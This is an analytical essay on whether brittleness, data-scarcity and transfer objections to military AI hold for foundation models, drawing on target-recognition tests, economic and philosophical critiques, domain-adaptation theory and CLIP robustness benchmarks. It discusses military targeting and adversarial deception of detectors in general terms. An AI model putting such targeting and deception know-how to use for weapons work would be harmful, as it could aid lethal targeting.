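# Do the brittleness and data-scarcity objections to military AI hold for foundation models?

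## The three objections and what a foundation model is

In machine learning, a program fits its behavior to example data instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. Armed forces use it to find vehicles in drone video, sort sensor signals and sift intelligence. Critics have argued since the late 2010s that it is poorly suited to war because it fails when conditions change, needs combat data that hardly exist, and can't transfer what it learns in one place to another. Most of them had in mind models that do a single task. The field has since moved to foundation models, which first learn from very large and varied collections of text or images and then take on particular tasks. It is unclear how much of the earlier criticism applies to them.

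A U.S. Air Force test illustrates the problem. In December 2021 Major General Daniel Simpson, then assistant deputy chief of staff for intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance, described an experimental target-recognition program. *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* (Defense One, 2021) reports that the program had learned from a sensor that viewed a single surface-to-surface missile at an oblique angle. The testers then gave it data from a different sensor, which viewed several missiles from almost straight above. Simpson said the program was right "maybe about 25 percent of the time" but reported about 90% confidence. He blamed the data rather than the algorithm, saying "we fed it the wrong training data."

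The program's confidence worried Simpson more than its accuracy. A recognition program usually attaches a confidence score to each answer, and the score is useful only if it matches how often such answers are right. Roughly nine in ten answers with a score of 90% should be right, but here roughly one in four was. Anyone who used the scores to decide which answers to check would have had no warning of the errors.

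Engineers call this kind of mismatch a distribution shift, a difference between the data a model learned from and the data it receives in use. Yang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models*, write it as p_train ≠ p_test, where p is the probability distribution of inputs x and correct answers y, and they classify shifts by which part of the distribution changes. In covariate shift, the inputs change but the relation between input and answer, p(y|x), does not. A missile seen from above, for example, is still a missile. In label shift, the mix of answers changes, as when launchers go from appearing in one frame in a thousand to one in twenty. In concept shift, p(y|x) itself changes, so the same picture calls for a different answer. This happens when one side begins to arm a type of civilian truck, and recognizing the truck more accurately does not solve the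 problem. Inputs unlike those in the training data, whatever the cause, are called out-of-distribution.

Brittleness is a sharp loss of accuracy under a modest shift, often without a loss of confidence. *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (2020) defines a brittle component as one that works very well within some bounds and fails easily outside them, so a program that performs badly everywhere isn't brittle. Whether the shift in Simpson's test was modest is debatable. Defense One calls it "a subtle tweak", but the sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed together, and the account doesn't show which change caused the failure. It also doesn't give the number of test images, or the accuracy from the original angle beyond the remark that the program did well when conditions were perfect. The test is therefore only anecdotal evidence, though the account is candid and comes from someone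 with no reason to make the program look bad. Air Force Times still cited it in a 2026 article about the war with Iran as a result "in real conditions", although Simpson described a test with a second sensor.

The obvious fix is to collect more of the missing data. A program like this one needs labeled data, which are examples to which a person or a process has attached the right answer. These are harder to collect in war than in commerce. A driverless car company can send out another car to film pedestrians at dusk, but the Air Force cannot order pictures of Russian or Chinese missiles from every angle. Moving to another theater, the region in which a war or campaign takes place, causes the same problem on a larger scale, because terrain, weather, equipment and camouflage change all at once. Transfer is how well what a model learned from one set of data applies to another.

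Skeptics make three objections to military AI. They argue that machine learning fails under distribution shift, that the labeled combat data that might fix this are scarce, and that a model trained for one theater transfers poorly to the next. These objections reinforce each other, since brittleness would matter much less if an army could collect new training data whenever it moved.

### Who raised the objections, and about which systems

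Defense One took the definition of brittleness it applied to the missile test from Missy Cummings's *The Surprising Brittleness of AI* (2020), which calls an algorithm brittle when it "cannot generalize or adapt to conditions outside a narrow set of assumptions". Cummings, an engineering professor and former Navy aviator, drew her cases mostly from driverless cars, not weapons: lane markings half under snow, a traffic sign behind a branch, a stop sign with four stickers that an algorithm misread as a 45-mile-an-hour limit. She argues that an algorithm needs tens of thousands of similar images to learn a stop sign, and that it learns from them only that certain mathematical relationships go with a certain label. Each new obstruction then requires more images, and she doubts that engineers can keep collecting them. Her evidence concerns vision models that learned from labeled pictures of one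 kind of scene, but she concludes that machine learning as a whole does not learn to perceive in a way that generalizes under uncertainty. That conclusion covers every way of training a model, including ways that hardly existed when she wrote.

Tom Stefanick made the data-scarcity objection in a Brookings commentary, *Why the AI revolution hasn't swept the military*. People who post pictures online add captions, hashtags and locations, which gives internet firms free labels, and hardly any of them are trying to corrupt the data. An army has to build sensors, pay people to label the data, and then check it for deception, because an adversary tries to hide or falsify the signals the army most wants. Stefanick made an exception for satellite images and other data that sensors gather in bulk, where he thought the methods did well. The rest of his argument depends on the premise that deep learning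 (machine learning with many-layered neural networks) requires a lot of accurately labeled data for each separate problem.

In *The Battle with Data* (2022), Marine Lieutenant Colonel Ryan Whitty brings the objections together for military readers. He writes that current methods "train a computer system to do one task very well". Thousands or millions of labeled pictures of birds and stop signs already exist, but correct labels for military sensor data are often scarce. An algorithm also "may completely fail to work" on something new that a person could adjust to. Whitty recommends retraining the system as the enemy's equipment changes, testing it again, and comparing the new scores with the old, though he admits that the pace of battle may not allow it. He also notes that both sides can exploit this weakness, and suggests that painting an aircraft a new shade might be enough to spoil the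 data an adversary has already gathered.

Others made the same case about the same kind of system. CNA (2020), a research organization that works for the U.S. Navy, expressly limited its warning to "narrow AI", which performs well only on well-defined, focused tasks and becomes riskier as problems get messier. Jatho and Kroll (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence: Too Fragile to Fight?*, wrote about automatic target recognition and argued that a model trained to cope with one kind of image distortion, such as dirt on the lens, gets no better at coping with any other. If that holds in general, training against distortions one at a time won't make a model reliable. Poor transfer between places has been written about the least of the three, though practitioners met it early. The head of Project Maven, the Pentagon's program for finding objects in drone video, said its models needed refinement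 on site because the ground had more scrub and fewer buildings than their training video, as Government Executive reported in *The Pentagon's New Artificial Intelligence Is Already Hunting Terrorists* (2017). Goldfarb and Lindsay (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence in War*, and Cameron Hunter and Bleddyn Bowen (2022), in the *Journal of Strategic Studies*, made more philosophical criticisms about judgment and command.

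### How a foundation model differs

*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (Bommasani et al., 2021) introduced the term "foundation model" for any model that is trained on broad data and that people can adapt to a wide range of tasks. This broad training, called pretraining, usually works by self-supervision, in which the right answers come from the data itself, so nobody has to label it for the purpose. For example, a language model predicts the hidden next word in a passage, and training adjusts the model's internal numbers according to the error. An image model may learn by matching photographs to their existing captions. A model that takes images and text together is called a vision-language model.

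A narrow model for spotting tanks, by contrast, learns from labeled pictures of tanks and of other things, and if all those pictures show desert, it learns to spot tanks only in desert. The line between narrow and foundation models is not sharp, because many narrow detectors of the 2010s started from a network already trained to sort ordinary photographs, a modest form of pretraining. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) names breadth of training data and range of uses as the two features that separate the classes, and acknowledges that breadth is hard to define. Pretraining has since grown in scale and variety, and training for a specific task can sometimes take less labeled data.

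That second stage takes several forms. In zero-shot use, the model gets no labeled examples of the task. For example, a vision-language model can compare a picture with the phrases "a photo of a tank" and "a photo of a truck" and pick the closer match. In few-shot use, the model gets a handful of labeled examples, sometimes placed directly in the prompt, which leaves the model unchanged. In fine-tuning, engineers continue training the model on a smaller labeled set for the task. *Foundation models in brief* (2022) attributes all of these uses to pretraining, which produces a model that can turn data into a general-purpose representation, a list of numbers that many tasks can reuse.

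The least demanding way to use the representation is to leave the pretrained model unchanged and train only a small classifier on top of it. The large model is then called a fixed, or frozen, feature extractor. It turns an image x into a list of numbers f(x), perhaps 768 of them. The classifier computes a score for each class as Wf(x) + b, where W is a table of weights and b a short list of offsets, and picks the class with the highest score. For five types of vehicle, that means fitting 5 × 768 + 5 = 3,845 numbers, compared with tens of millions or more in the whole network. With so few adjustable numbers, the classifier has less room to memorize incidental details of a small training set, which is why a few dozen labeled images can be enough. But if the frozen model gives two variants of a launcher nearly the same list of numbers, no classifier of this kind will tell them apart reliably.

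Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, goes a step further and changes the representation itself, cheaply. A neural network consists largely of tables of weights, each of which turns an input x into an output W₀x. Ordinary fine-tuning adjusts every entry in W₀. Hu and colleagues, in *LoRA* (2021), froze W₀ and added a correction made from two thin tables, so that the output becomes

y = W₀x + BAx

A reduces the input to r numbers and B expands them back to full size, with r much smaller than either dimension of W₀. For a 4,096 by 4,096 table, full fine-tuning adjusts about 16.8 million entries. With r = 8, the two thin tables hold 65,536 entries between them, 256 times fewer. On GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion weights, the method can reduce the number of trained weights by a factor of 10,000, with results as good as full fine-tuning or better. B usually starts at zero, as *BaLoRA* (2026)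 explains, so the adapted model begins as an exact copy of the pretrained one and changes only through training on the new examples. After training, engineers can add BA to W₀, so the model runs no slower than before.

This doesn't refute the objections, but it does challenge one of their premises. Stefanick's captions and hashtags, the free labels that armies lack, are the kind of material vision-language models learn from, and an army can now fine-tune a finished model on the little data it has. This helps only if features learned from holiday photographs and news pictures are useful for recognizing a launcher under netting from above. They may be useless for synthetic aperture radar (SAR), which forms images through cloud and darkness that look nothing like photographs. ("Synthetic" refers to the antenna, not to artificial data.) Stefanick's other premise, that an enemy hides and falsifies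 what an army wants to learn, is unaffected.

### The same objections, now about large models

In December 2025, Morgan Plummer, a former Army officer and defense official now at the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, restated all three objections in *The Case for Caution* (Plummer, 2025). He wrote that AI models "currently display brittleness in ways that matter both tactically and operationally". His first examples were large language models, whose fabrications sound highly confident. He also cited vision systems that simple camouflage defeats, including one that missed marines advancing under a cardboard box. He argued that combat data are "messy or absent" and that commercial success shows only that AI works where data are plentiful and failure means lost time or money.

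The article's advice against reorganizing the U.S. military around AI may well be sound, and Plummer wants the military to use AI now for intelligence analysis, logistics and administration. But the article is weaker evidence about foundation models than it appears. When a language model invents a fact, distribution shift is not necessarily the cause, since these models also invent facts about familiar subjects. The cardboard box example shows a weakness in the sensors and software of one autonomous weapon, and the article does not say whether a pretrained model was involved. Plummer also doubts transfer from commerce to combat, which is a bigger change than moving from one theater to another.

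Cummings also extends her own argument to generative AI in *Prohibiting Generative AI in any Form of Weapon Control* (2025), where she wants such models kept out of weapons until somebody can predict when they will fabricate an answer. She cites studies in which language models did markedly worse on out-of-distribution problems, and she illustrates mislabeling with an imagined drone that mistakes a truck for a tank with high confidence. Many of her numbers come from GPT-4, which newer models have overtaken, so they are weak evidence about current systems, but her demand for predictable failure does not depend on them.

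New Lines Institute (2026) makes a similar demand of "even the most capable models". It says they come with no guarantee of performance, and it would not trust them to run unsupervised where a failure could do harm. A higher average score does not provide that guarantee. Nuclear war is the extreme case of data scarcity because, as AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* points out, there are no training data for it. Yang and colleagues, who survey the technical literature and do not oppose the technology, still describe very large models as "fundamentally bounded by their training data" and prone to confident errors outside it.

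### What would count as evidence

Cummings and Plummer state the objections so generally that they can't be proved wrong, because almost any system fails somewhere. The objections become testable when a foundation model is compared with another system, and the natural choice is a narrow model trained on the same labeled examples.

The brittleness objection is that a foundation model adapted to a military task loses about as much accuracy under a modest shift in conditions as the narrow model does, and stays just as confident. *WILDS* (2020), a collection of ten datasets with shifts that occur in practice, shows how to test this. Testers group the data by source (satellite images by region, for instance), train the model on some groups, test it on groups it has never seen, and report accuracy for the worst group as well as the average. Similar losses for both models would support the objection.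 A clearly smaller loss for the foundation model would count against it, provided that the model also did well before the shift, since one that falls from 60% to 55% has lost little accuracy but is still useless. Confidence needs a separate check, because a model that dropped to 25% accuracy and reported 25% confidence would be a poor targeting aid but far less dangerous than Simpson's. With large models, pretraining on much of the internet may also have included the test images, in which case the test would not measure performance under unfamiliar conditions.

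Skeptics who cite data scarcity claim that pretraining does not much reduce the number of labeled combat images a model needs to reach a useful accuracy. The test is to give a foundation model and a narrow model five, then fifty, then five hundred labeled examples of each vehicle and compare their accuracy at each step. If the two accuracy curves lie close together, the objection Stefanick and Whitty raised about earlier models also holds for foundation models. If the foundation model needs only ten images to match the accuracy the narrow model reaches with a thousand, the objection is much weaker for that task. Success with synthetic data, which a simulation or a generative model produces instead of a sensor, would also weaken the objection, but only if the final score comes from real images. The loss of accuracy between synthetic and real images is called the synthetic-to-real gap. The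 result also depends on the target, because the internet has many photographs of old Soviet tanks but may have none of a jammer that entered service last month.

Even if zero-shot use removes the need for a training set entirely, an army still needs labeled images to test whether the model works. Estimating an accuracy near 90% to within three percentage points, at the usual 95% confidence level, takes about 384 labeled test images (1.96² × 0.9 × 0.1 ÷ 0.03²). An army that wants separate figures for snow, dusk and camouflage needs about that many for each.

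According to the claim about transfer, a model adapted in one theater loses much of its accuracy in another and needs a large new set of local labels to recover it. A fair test would measure the loss on arrival and again after retraining on a few days' worth of local examples, since an army could tolerate a drop that fifty new images repair. It would also compare the model with one trained in the second theater from the start, because that theater may simply be harder. The results would support the claim if the loss were large and persisted after the retraining, and would count against it otherwise.

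Such a test mostly captures covariate shift, such as new soil, light or buildings, rather than concept shift, where the correct label for the same image changes. For example, a type of farm truck that was harmless in the last war may carry rockets in this one. Pretraining on images cannot supply the new label, so someone has to provide it through new labelled data or perhaps, for a vision-language model, a sentence in the prompt.

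## Arguments from theory for and against the objections

Some critics think the problem with military AI lies in war itself, so a comparison of accuracy curves would not satisfy them. On this view, the problem would remain however well a model did on tests, and replacing narrow models with foundation models would change little. The economist Avi Goldfarb and the political scientist Jon Lindsay reach a similar view through economic reasoning.

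### Cheaper prediction, scarcer complements

Goldfarb and Lindsay describe recent progress in machine learning as a fall in the cost of prediction, which they define as "the process of filling in missing information". This includes both naming the vehicle in a photograph and guessing where it will be tomorrow. A decision also requires data, an action, and judgment. They use "judgment" to mean deciding what each outcome is worth, such as how much destroying a launcher matters compared with the risk to the people living next to it.

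Goldfarb and Lindsay argue that cheaper prediction should raise the demand for data and judgment, just as people buy more butter when bread gets cheaper because they eat the two together. A machine can take over a whole task only if good data are plentiful and somebody can state the judgment in advance. In medicine, for example, some diagnoses point to one treatment, so a developer could fix the response once for every patient, but with diabetes and depression a doctor has to decide case by case.

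War is usually short of both good data and clear judgment. Goldfarb and Lindsay still expect AI to take over much of logistics and administration, where peacetime bureaucracies keep good records and the goals are clear. They would have people and machines work together on intelligence and planning, where data are plentiful but judgments are hard, and leave strategy and command to people. They worry about targeting because an officer may be able to state the goal precisely while the data are poor, leading the machine to carry out a clear instruction on the wrong object. They also write that once AI is good at solving one problem, "a savvy adversary will attempt to change the problem". Their later journal article, *Prediction and Judgment* (2022), concludes that heavier reliance on AI makes people more important in war.

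A military AI system needs examples to learn what a launcher looks like, and it needs observations to find out whether there is a launcher in the wood tonight. Pretraining may reduce the need for local examples, but it supplies no observations, so it answers at most part of the data-scarcity objection. Brenner (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Surprise*, gives several reasons why states often lack the data to avoid a strategic surprise, including spoofing, corrupted data, secrecy rules and legal limits. Using a bigger model does not remove any of these obstacles.

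Goldfarb and Lindsay's claim about judgment requires that people can't settle most military judgments in advance. It isn't enough that no amount of data can tell a state what it should be willing to lose. With a narrow model, someone has to express the judgment as numbers or fixed rules, but a language model can take a commander's intent in ordinary sentences and apply it to a case the commander never mentioned. If it did this well, machines would readily supply judgment as well as prediction, and judgment would no longer be the scarce complement to prediction.

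Their best answer is probably that such a model only predicts what the commander would have wanted. Like any other prediction, this one can be wrong. It concerns a person in circumstances that few records cover, and it is most likely to fail in the unusual cases where guidance matters most. The answer also leaves open who is responsible for the result, and greater accuracy would not settle that question.

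The objection that an adversary can change the problem also applies to foundation models, but it is less damaging than it sounds. Such changes trouble human analysts too, so the relevant comparison is how quickly models and analysts recover. If a sentence or ten pictures can convey the change, an operator who can use them to redirect a model will recover sooner than one who has to assemble a new training set.

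Lindsay returned to this theme after ChatGPT's release in *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (2023). He asked the chatbot about military uses of AI and got a familiar list, from autonomous weapons to predictive maintenance, but its answer didn't address whether the economic conditions that produced ChatGPT have any counterpart in war. Commercial AI relies on abundant data, many repetitions to learn from, and companies that submit to the rule of law. War is rare, unpredictable and anarchic, so commercial success may be a poor guide to combat. He expects armies to use AI mostly in orderly settings, and to add bureaucracy to make settings orderly enough.

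This claim concerns the conditions for building and running AI, so it applies to large models as well as small ones. It is somewhat weaker when peacetime provides the repeated examples a model needs, or when a war lasts long enough to produce them. Lindsay's remark that war "at machine speed" is ten years away, and always will be, is a forecast about technology that doesn't follow from his arguments about institutions.

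### Whether command needs another kind of reasoning

Goldfarb and Lindsay think war lacks the conditions in which AI works well, which leaves open whether better data could help. In *We'll Never Have a Model of an AI Major-General* (2023), Cameron Hunter and Bleddyn Bowen argue that command takes a kind of reasoning that machine learning doesn't do, in which case better data wouldn't help.

That reasoning is abduction, or inference to the best explanation. It starts from a puzzling fact and looks for the hypothesis that would best account for it, whereas deduction applies a general rule to a case and induction draws a general pattern from many cases. Suppose an enemy brigade's radios go silent. An officer reasoning by induction recalls that silence came before a withdrawal in seven of the last ten cases, and expects a withdrawal. An officer reasoning by abduction asks why this brigade would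 go silent tonight, and considers an attack, a broken relay station, or a trick by an enemy who knows that silence has usually preceded a withdrawal.

The argument is short. War demands decisions based on abduction, machine learning relies on induction, and neither kind of inference can stand in for the other. AI will therefore be of limited use in command, at the tactical level as well as the strategic, and more data or computing power won't change that. Johnson (2022), in *Automating the OODA loop in the age of intelligent machines*, makes much the same complaint about inductive logic in narrow AI. (The OODA loop, for observe, orient, decide, act, is a common model of military decisions.)

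Hunter and Bowen had narrow models in mind. They treat "machine learning" and "narrow AI" as the same thing, and in a note they dismiss general AI as science fiction, relying on Erik Larson's book *The Myth of AI*. Several of their examples are programs that play games, such as Deep Blue at chess and AlphaGo at Go. They also endorse Goldfarb and Lindsay's doubts about a program that beat a human F-16 pilot in a simulated dogfight in 2020, because a simpler threat fooled it after it had become too used to complex ones. But their argument doesn't depend on these examples. Pretraining is also induction, on a very large scale, so if their premises are true, they rule out foundation models too.

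The argument depends on a doubtful premise, that a system produced by induction can only perform induction. Training fits a network's weights to examples, but we can't infer from this alone what the trained network computes. A network will predict the next line of a detective story or a medical case report better if it can work out which explanation fits the clues.

One can also write part of abduction as a calculation. The score for each hypothesis h is P(h) × P(e|h), its prior probability multiplied by the probability of the evidence e if h is true. Suppose the officer gives withdrawal a probability of 0.7 and attack 0.2, and then learns that fuel trucks are moving toward the front. If that would happen in 5% of withdrawals and 60% of attacks, withdrawal scores 0.035 and attack 0.12, so attack is now the better explanation. Thinking of the hypotheses is harder than scoring them, and a model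 that has learned from a very wide range of text may help with that. Pfaff (2026), in *Fighting with Data*, a U.S. Army War College monograph, expects machines to take over more of the work of proposing explanations as command systems divide thinking between people and software.

Hunter and Bowen could reply that a model will most readily propose the explanations that are common in its training text, and that an enemy planning a deception will try to make one of those look right. This is a serious reason for caution, but it doesn't show that models can't help in principle, because it concerns their reliability, which more data or better training might improve.

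The argument depends on what "abduction" means. If it means finding good explanations for unfamiliar situations, experiments can show whether models do it, and ARC-AGI-3, which tests whether a system can work out the rules of games it has never seen, is relevant evidence. If it means an inner act of insight that no performance could demonstrate, a machine might lack it and still give a commander good advice, so it doesn't follow that the machine's usefulness is limited.

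Hunter and Bowen identify undecidability as the biggest hurdle. A problem is undecidable if no algorithm can answer every instance of it correctly. They cite a 2019 proof by Alex Churchill and colleagues that the card game *Magic: The Gathering* can produce positions whose outcome is undecidable, and war is at least as complex. But people play *Magic* well without a method that works for every possible position. If undecidability ruled out good command by a machine, it would also rule out good command by a general, unless generals can do something that no algorithm can.

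### A bound on error in a new setting

None of this says how much accuracy a model should lose when conditions change. A theorem from domain adaptation, the study of models that learn in one setting and work in another, at least puts a ceiling on the loss. Shai Ben-David and colleagues gave the standard version in *A Theory of Learning from Different Domains* (2010). Take a collection H of rules that sort inputs into two classes, such as all the small classifiers that engineers could put on top of a frozen model. Then for every rule h in H,

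e_new(h) ≤ e_old(h) + D + λ

Here e_old(h) and e_new(h) are the rule's error rates in the old and new settings. D measures how far the settings differ. Any two rules in H disagree on some share of the old inputs and some share of the new ones, and D is the largest gap between those shares that any pair of rules can produce. Engineers can estimate D without labels, because it compares the rules with each other rather than with the correct labels. λ is the lowest sum of old and new error that any single rule in H achieves.

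The proof compares h with the best shared rule, h*. In the new setting, h can be wrong only where h* is wrong or where the two disagree. They disagree at most D more often in the new setting than in the old one. In the old setting, they can disagree only where one of them is wrong, so at most e_old(h) + e_old(h*) of the time. Adding these up gives the bound. If a detector is wrong on 4% of images in the old setting, D is 10 percentage points and λ is 3%, its error in the new setting can't exceed 17%.

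Broad pretraining can shrink the first two terms. Good features let a classifier reach a low e_old(h) with few labels. They can also reduce D if they capture what distinguishes a tank from other vehicles and leave out the soil and the light, so that desert and forest images give similar lists of numbers. A smaller H can also reduce D, because it contains fewer pairs of rules that could produce a large gap. This is a theoretical reason to train a small classifier on a frozen model rather than adjust every weight, though adjusting more weights may lower e_old(h). How far large models achieve any of this has to be measured on benchmarks.

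Pretraining can lower λ too, when a narrow model's features are too poor for any single rule to work in both settings. But it can also raise λ without anyone noticing. If the representation fails to distinguish two launcher variants, D may be small because the settings look alike, while λ is high.

Concept shift sets a minimum value for λ. Suppose the farm truck that carries rockets only in the new theater appears in 4% of the images from both. A rule that labels the truck harmless gets those images wrong in the new theater, and a rule that labels it a target gets them wrong in the old one. λ is therefore at least 4%, whatever the model learned in pretraining. Concept shift can occur without raising D, because the images from the two theaters may be identical.

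A single rule can be right in both places only if the model receives a different input in each. Adding a sentence about the trucks to the prompt would make the inputs differ.

Skeptics can't use the theorem to show that a model must fail, because the error can be low even when the upper bound is high. People who want to rely on the model are in a harder position, because calculating λ requires labels from the new setting, which the army lacks. Bounds of this type may also be too loose for practical use. Zhao (2026) notes in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on deep learning theory, that a valid bound can still be numerically loose. Zhao also notes that protection against an adversary is a different problem from natural distribution shift. The theorem compares two fixed settings, whereas an enemy who has studied a detector can choose the conditions it handles worst.

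### When targets become rare

The theorem limits total error, but an army may care more about whether a given alarm is right. That depends heavily on the base rate, the share of objects that are targets. Suppose a detector looks at 10,000 objects, finds 90% of the targets and gives false alarms on 5% of the other objects.

| | 20% are targets | 1% are targets | 1% are targets, false alarms cut to 0.2% |
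|---|---|---|---|
| Targets present | 2,000 | 100 | 100 |
| Targets found | 1,800 | 90 | 90 |
| False alarms | 400 | 495 | about 20 |
| Share of alarms that are right | 82% | 15% | 82% |

When targets fall from 20% of objects to 1%, the same detector's total error falls from 6% to about 5%, because it errs less often on non-targets than on targets and there are now more non-targets. Yet most of its alarms are now wrong. If a confidence score of 82% was well calibrated when targets were 20% of objects, it is badly overconfident when they are 1%, even though the detector recognizes vehicles as well as before.

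For an alarm to be as reliable when 1 object in 100 is a target as when 1 in 5 is, the detector's false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.2%, assuming it still finds 90% of targets. By Bayes' rule, an alarm now multiplies the odds that an object is a target by 0.90 ÷ 0.05, or 18. Starting from odds of 1 to 4, that gives 4.5 to 1, or an 82% chance that the object is a target. Starting from 1 to 99, it gives about 1 to 5.5, or a 15% chance. Reaching 4.5 to 1 from there would take a multiplier of about 445, and 0.90 ÷ 445 is about 0.2%.

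The same arithmetic applies to a foundation model. It may well give fewer false alarms than a narrow model, but a 25-fold reduction would be hard to achieve and would barely change the score on an ordinary benchmark. On a test set that is half targets, cutting the false alarm rate from 5% to 0.2% raises accuracy only from 92.5% to 94.9%. The operator could instead require more evidence before each alarm, but the system would then miss more targets. Correcting the confidence scores for the new base rate would remove the overconfidence but none of the false alarms.

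A second sensor would help more. If a separate detector of the same quality had to confirm each alarm, and the two made mistakes independently, about 77% of the confirmed alarms would be right, though the pair would find only 81% of the targets. The independence assumption is weak, because a good decoy is built to fool both detectors.

### If intelligence were no longer the constraint

In January 2026 the RAND Corporation, a research organization that does much of its work for the U.S. military, published *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (Burdette et al., 2026). The report examines four competitions: quantity versus quality, hiding versus finding, centralized versus decentralized command, and cyber offense versus cyber defense. According to ScienceBlog's *Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable Robots*, it considers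 how war would change once AI removes human brainpower as a bottleneck. Because the report assumes that AI will do this, it is not evidence that foundation models have overcome brittleness, but it is useful for seeing which limits would remain if they had.

The RAND team analyzes quantity with the Lanchester square law, a model of attrition that defines a force's strength as the quality of each unit times the square of the number of units. In ScienceBlog's illustration, 300 advanced autonomous jets fight 950 cheap drones, and each jet has nine times the quality of a drone. The jets' strength is 9 × 300², or 810,000, and the drones' is 950², or 902,500, so the drones win.

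This version of the law assumes that each unit's quality stays constant, and brittleness would violate that assumption. If new camouflage cut the drones' effectiveness by a quarter, their strength would fall to about 677,000 and they would lose. Roughly 90 extra drones would make up for it. If the camouflage cut their effectiveness by three quarters, the force would need more than 1,800 drones in total. Adding cheap drones can therefore compensate for a moderately brittle model, but it is a poor answer to a severe failure, which is likely to affect the whole force at once if every drone runs a copy of the same model.

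The RAND team expects armies to keep mission command, in which senior leaders set objectives and local units decide how to reach them, rather than adopt a single AI general or swarms that decide everything for themselves. Forward units and headquarters would each still know things the other doesn't, however intelligent both became. Goldfarb and Lindsay's shortage of data therefore persists even when the RAND team assumes that intelligence is no longer scarce, but as a shortage of observations rather than training examples.

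The limits are clearest in hiding and finding. The team notes that even a superintelligent AI can't analyze information it doesn't have. Combining reports from many sensors into one picture is also NP-hard, so no known method is guaranteed to solve every case in a time that grows only moderately with its size. If three sensors each report ten objects, there are about 13 trillion ways to match the reports up. Adding five decoys that appear on all three sensors raises that to about 1.7 × 10²⁴. But NP-hardness alone is a weaker obstacle than it sounds, because it describes the worst case, and practical programs often find a good match without trying every possibility.

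Deception is the more serious problem. The RAND team describes "fog of war machines", AI systems that would manage decoys, fake radio traffic and the timing of movements to confuse observers. The idea goes back at least to *Military Deception* (2019), a War on the Rocks article by Edward Geist, who also worked on the RAND report, and Marjory Blumenthal. They pointed out that software for spotting fakes has to learn from examples known to be real, and that an enemy can spoil those examples by adding the telltale marks of a fake to its own genuine signals. If a decoy produces the same readings as a real launcher on every sensor an army has, no model, however intelligent, can use those readings to tell the two apart.

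## Benchmark tests of robustness to changed conditions

Theory can put an upper limit on the accuracy a model loses in a new setting, but researchers need experiments to measure the actual loss. Most public experiments start from ImageNet, a collection of about 1.28 million training photographs that people sorted into 1,000 classes, such as "payphone" and "rocking chair", with a separate set for testing. Researchers have since built test sets that keep ImageNet's classes but use different images. ImageNetV2 repeats the original collection process with new photographs, and ObjectNet shows objects from unusual angles against random backgrounds. ImageNet-Sketch consists of black-and-white drawings, while ImageNet-R contains paintings, patterns and other renditions. ObjectNet comes closest to the change of angle in Simpson's missile test, but none of the sets contains images from military sensors.

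### Separating robustness from accuracy

The simplest measure of robustness is the number of percentage points a model loses between the ordinary test and an altered one, but it can mislead. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, tested 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions. They found that a model's accuracy on ordinary photographs usually predicted its accuracy on differently collected ones. Better models did better on both, without having any special protection against change. To separate the two, they used effective robustness, which is a model's accuracy on shifted data minus the accuracy one would predict from its performance on ordinary data:

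ρ = a_shifted − β(a_ordinary)

Here β(x) is the accuracy on the shifted data that one would expect of a standard ImageNet model whose ordinary accuracy is x.

*Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (Fang, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) reports that most ImageNet models lose about 12 points on ImageNetV2. Suppose a standard model scores 75% on the ordinary test and 63% on ImageNetV2. If another model also scores 75% on the ordinary test but 69% on ImageNetV2, its effective robustness is 69 − 63 = 6 points.

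A model that goes from 90% to 84% also loses 6 points, yet its effective robustness may be zero. Taori and colleagues fit β as a straight line after converting each accuracy p to ln(p ÷ (1 − p)), a scale that stretches out differences near 100%. On that scale, 75% becomes 1.10 and 63% becomes 0.53, a drop of 0.57. If the line has a slope of 1, a standard model at 90% (2.20) also drops by 0.57, to 1.63, which converts back to 84%, so β predicts the full 6-point loss.

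An army that expects a specific shift should choose the model that is most accurate after it, even if another model has higher effective robustness. In an example from Taori and colleagues, one model's accuracy falls from 80% to 75% and another's from 90% to 76%. The first loses much less, but the second is still slightly more accurate after the shift. Effective robustness is more useful for judging whether a training method protects a model beyond making it more accurate in general.

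In 2020, hardly any method made image models more robust to natural changes. Training them to withstand artificial noise or blur seldom helped, which fits Jatho and Kroll's complaint about training against one distortion at a time. Only larger and more varied training data helped with several kinds of natural shift, and it did not help reliably. A model trained on a billion Instagram images gained 1.5 points of effective robustness, while one trained on 300 million images at Google scored −0.2 points.

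### CLIP and the dispute over its robustness

The first large gains came in 2021 with OpenAI's *CLIP*, a vision-language model trained on 400 million web images to pick out each image's accompanying text from 32,768 candidates. It matched the ImageNet accuracy of the original ResNet-50, a standard model, without using any of the 1.28 million labeled photographs that ResNet-50 had learned from. OpenAI said that CLIP closed up to 75% of the gap between performance on ImageNet and on the altered sets.

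On ImageNetV2, CLIP models lost about 6 points instead of 12. The difference was far larger on drawings. In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (2023), Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues estimated that a standard model with about 68% accuracy on ImageNet would score roughly 14% on ImageNet-Sketch. Their own copy of CLIP, which had nearly the same ImageNet accuracy, scored 50%, so its effective robustness was about 36 points. *Accuracy on the Line* (2021), which examines how closely ordinary and shifted accuracy are correlated, also places two CLIP models well above the usual line on all the natural shifts it tested.

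Much larger models have overtaken CLIP, but it remains the best-studied case because researchers can retrain copies of it on data they control, which outsiders can't do with the leading commercial models. Many later vision-language models also use a CLIP network to turn images into numbers, so its weaknesses may carry over to them.

Adapting CLIP to a specific task reduces its robustness advantage. When OpenAI fitted a small classifier on top of CLIP using ImageNet's labels, accuracy on ImageNet rose by almost 10%, but average accuracy on seven altered sets did not improve. *Interpreting CLIP* (2023) reports that fine-tuning on ImageNet made CLIP models less robust, though they remained much more robust than models trained only on ImageNet, which typically lost more than half their accuracy on the altered sets. An army that fine-tunes a large model on its own imagery, then tests it on more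 of the same imagery, may therefore see a gain that mostly disappears in a different theater.

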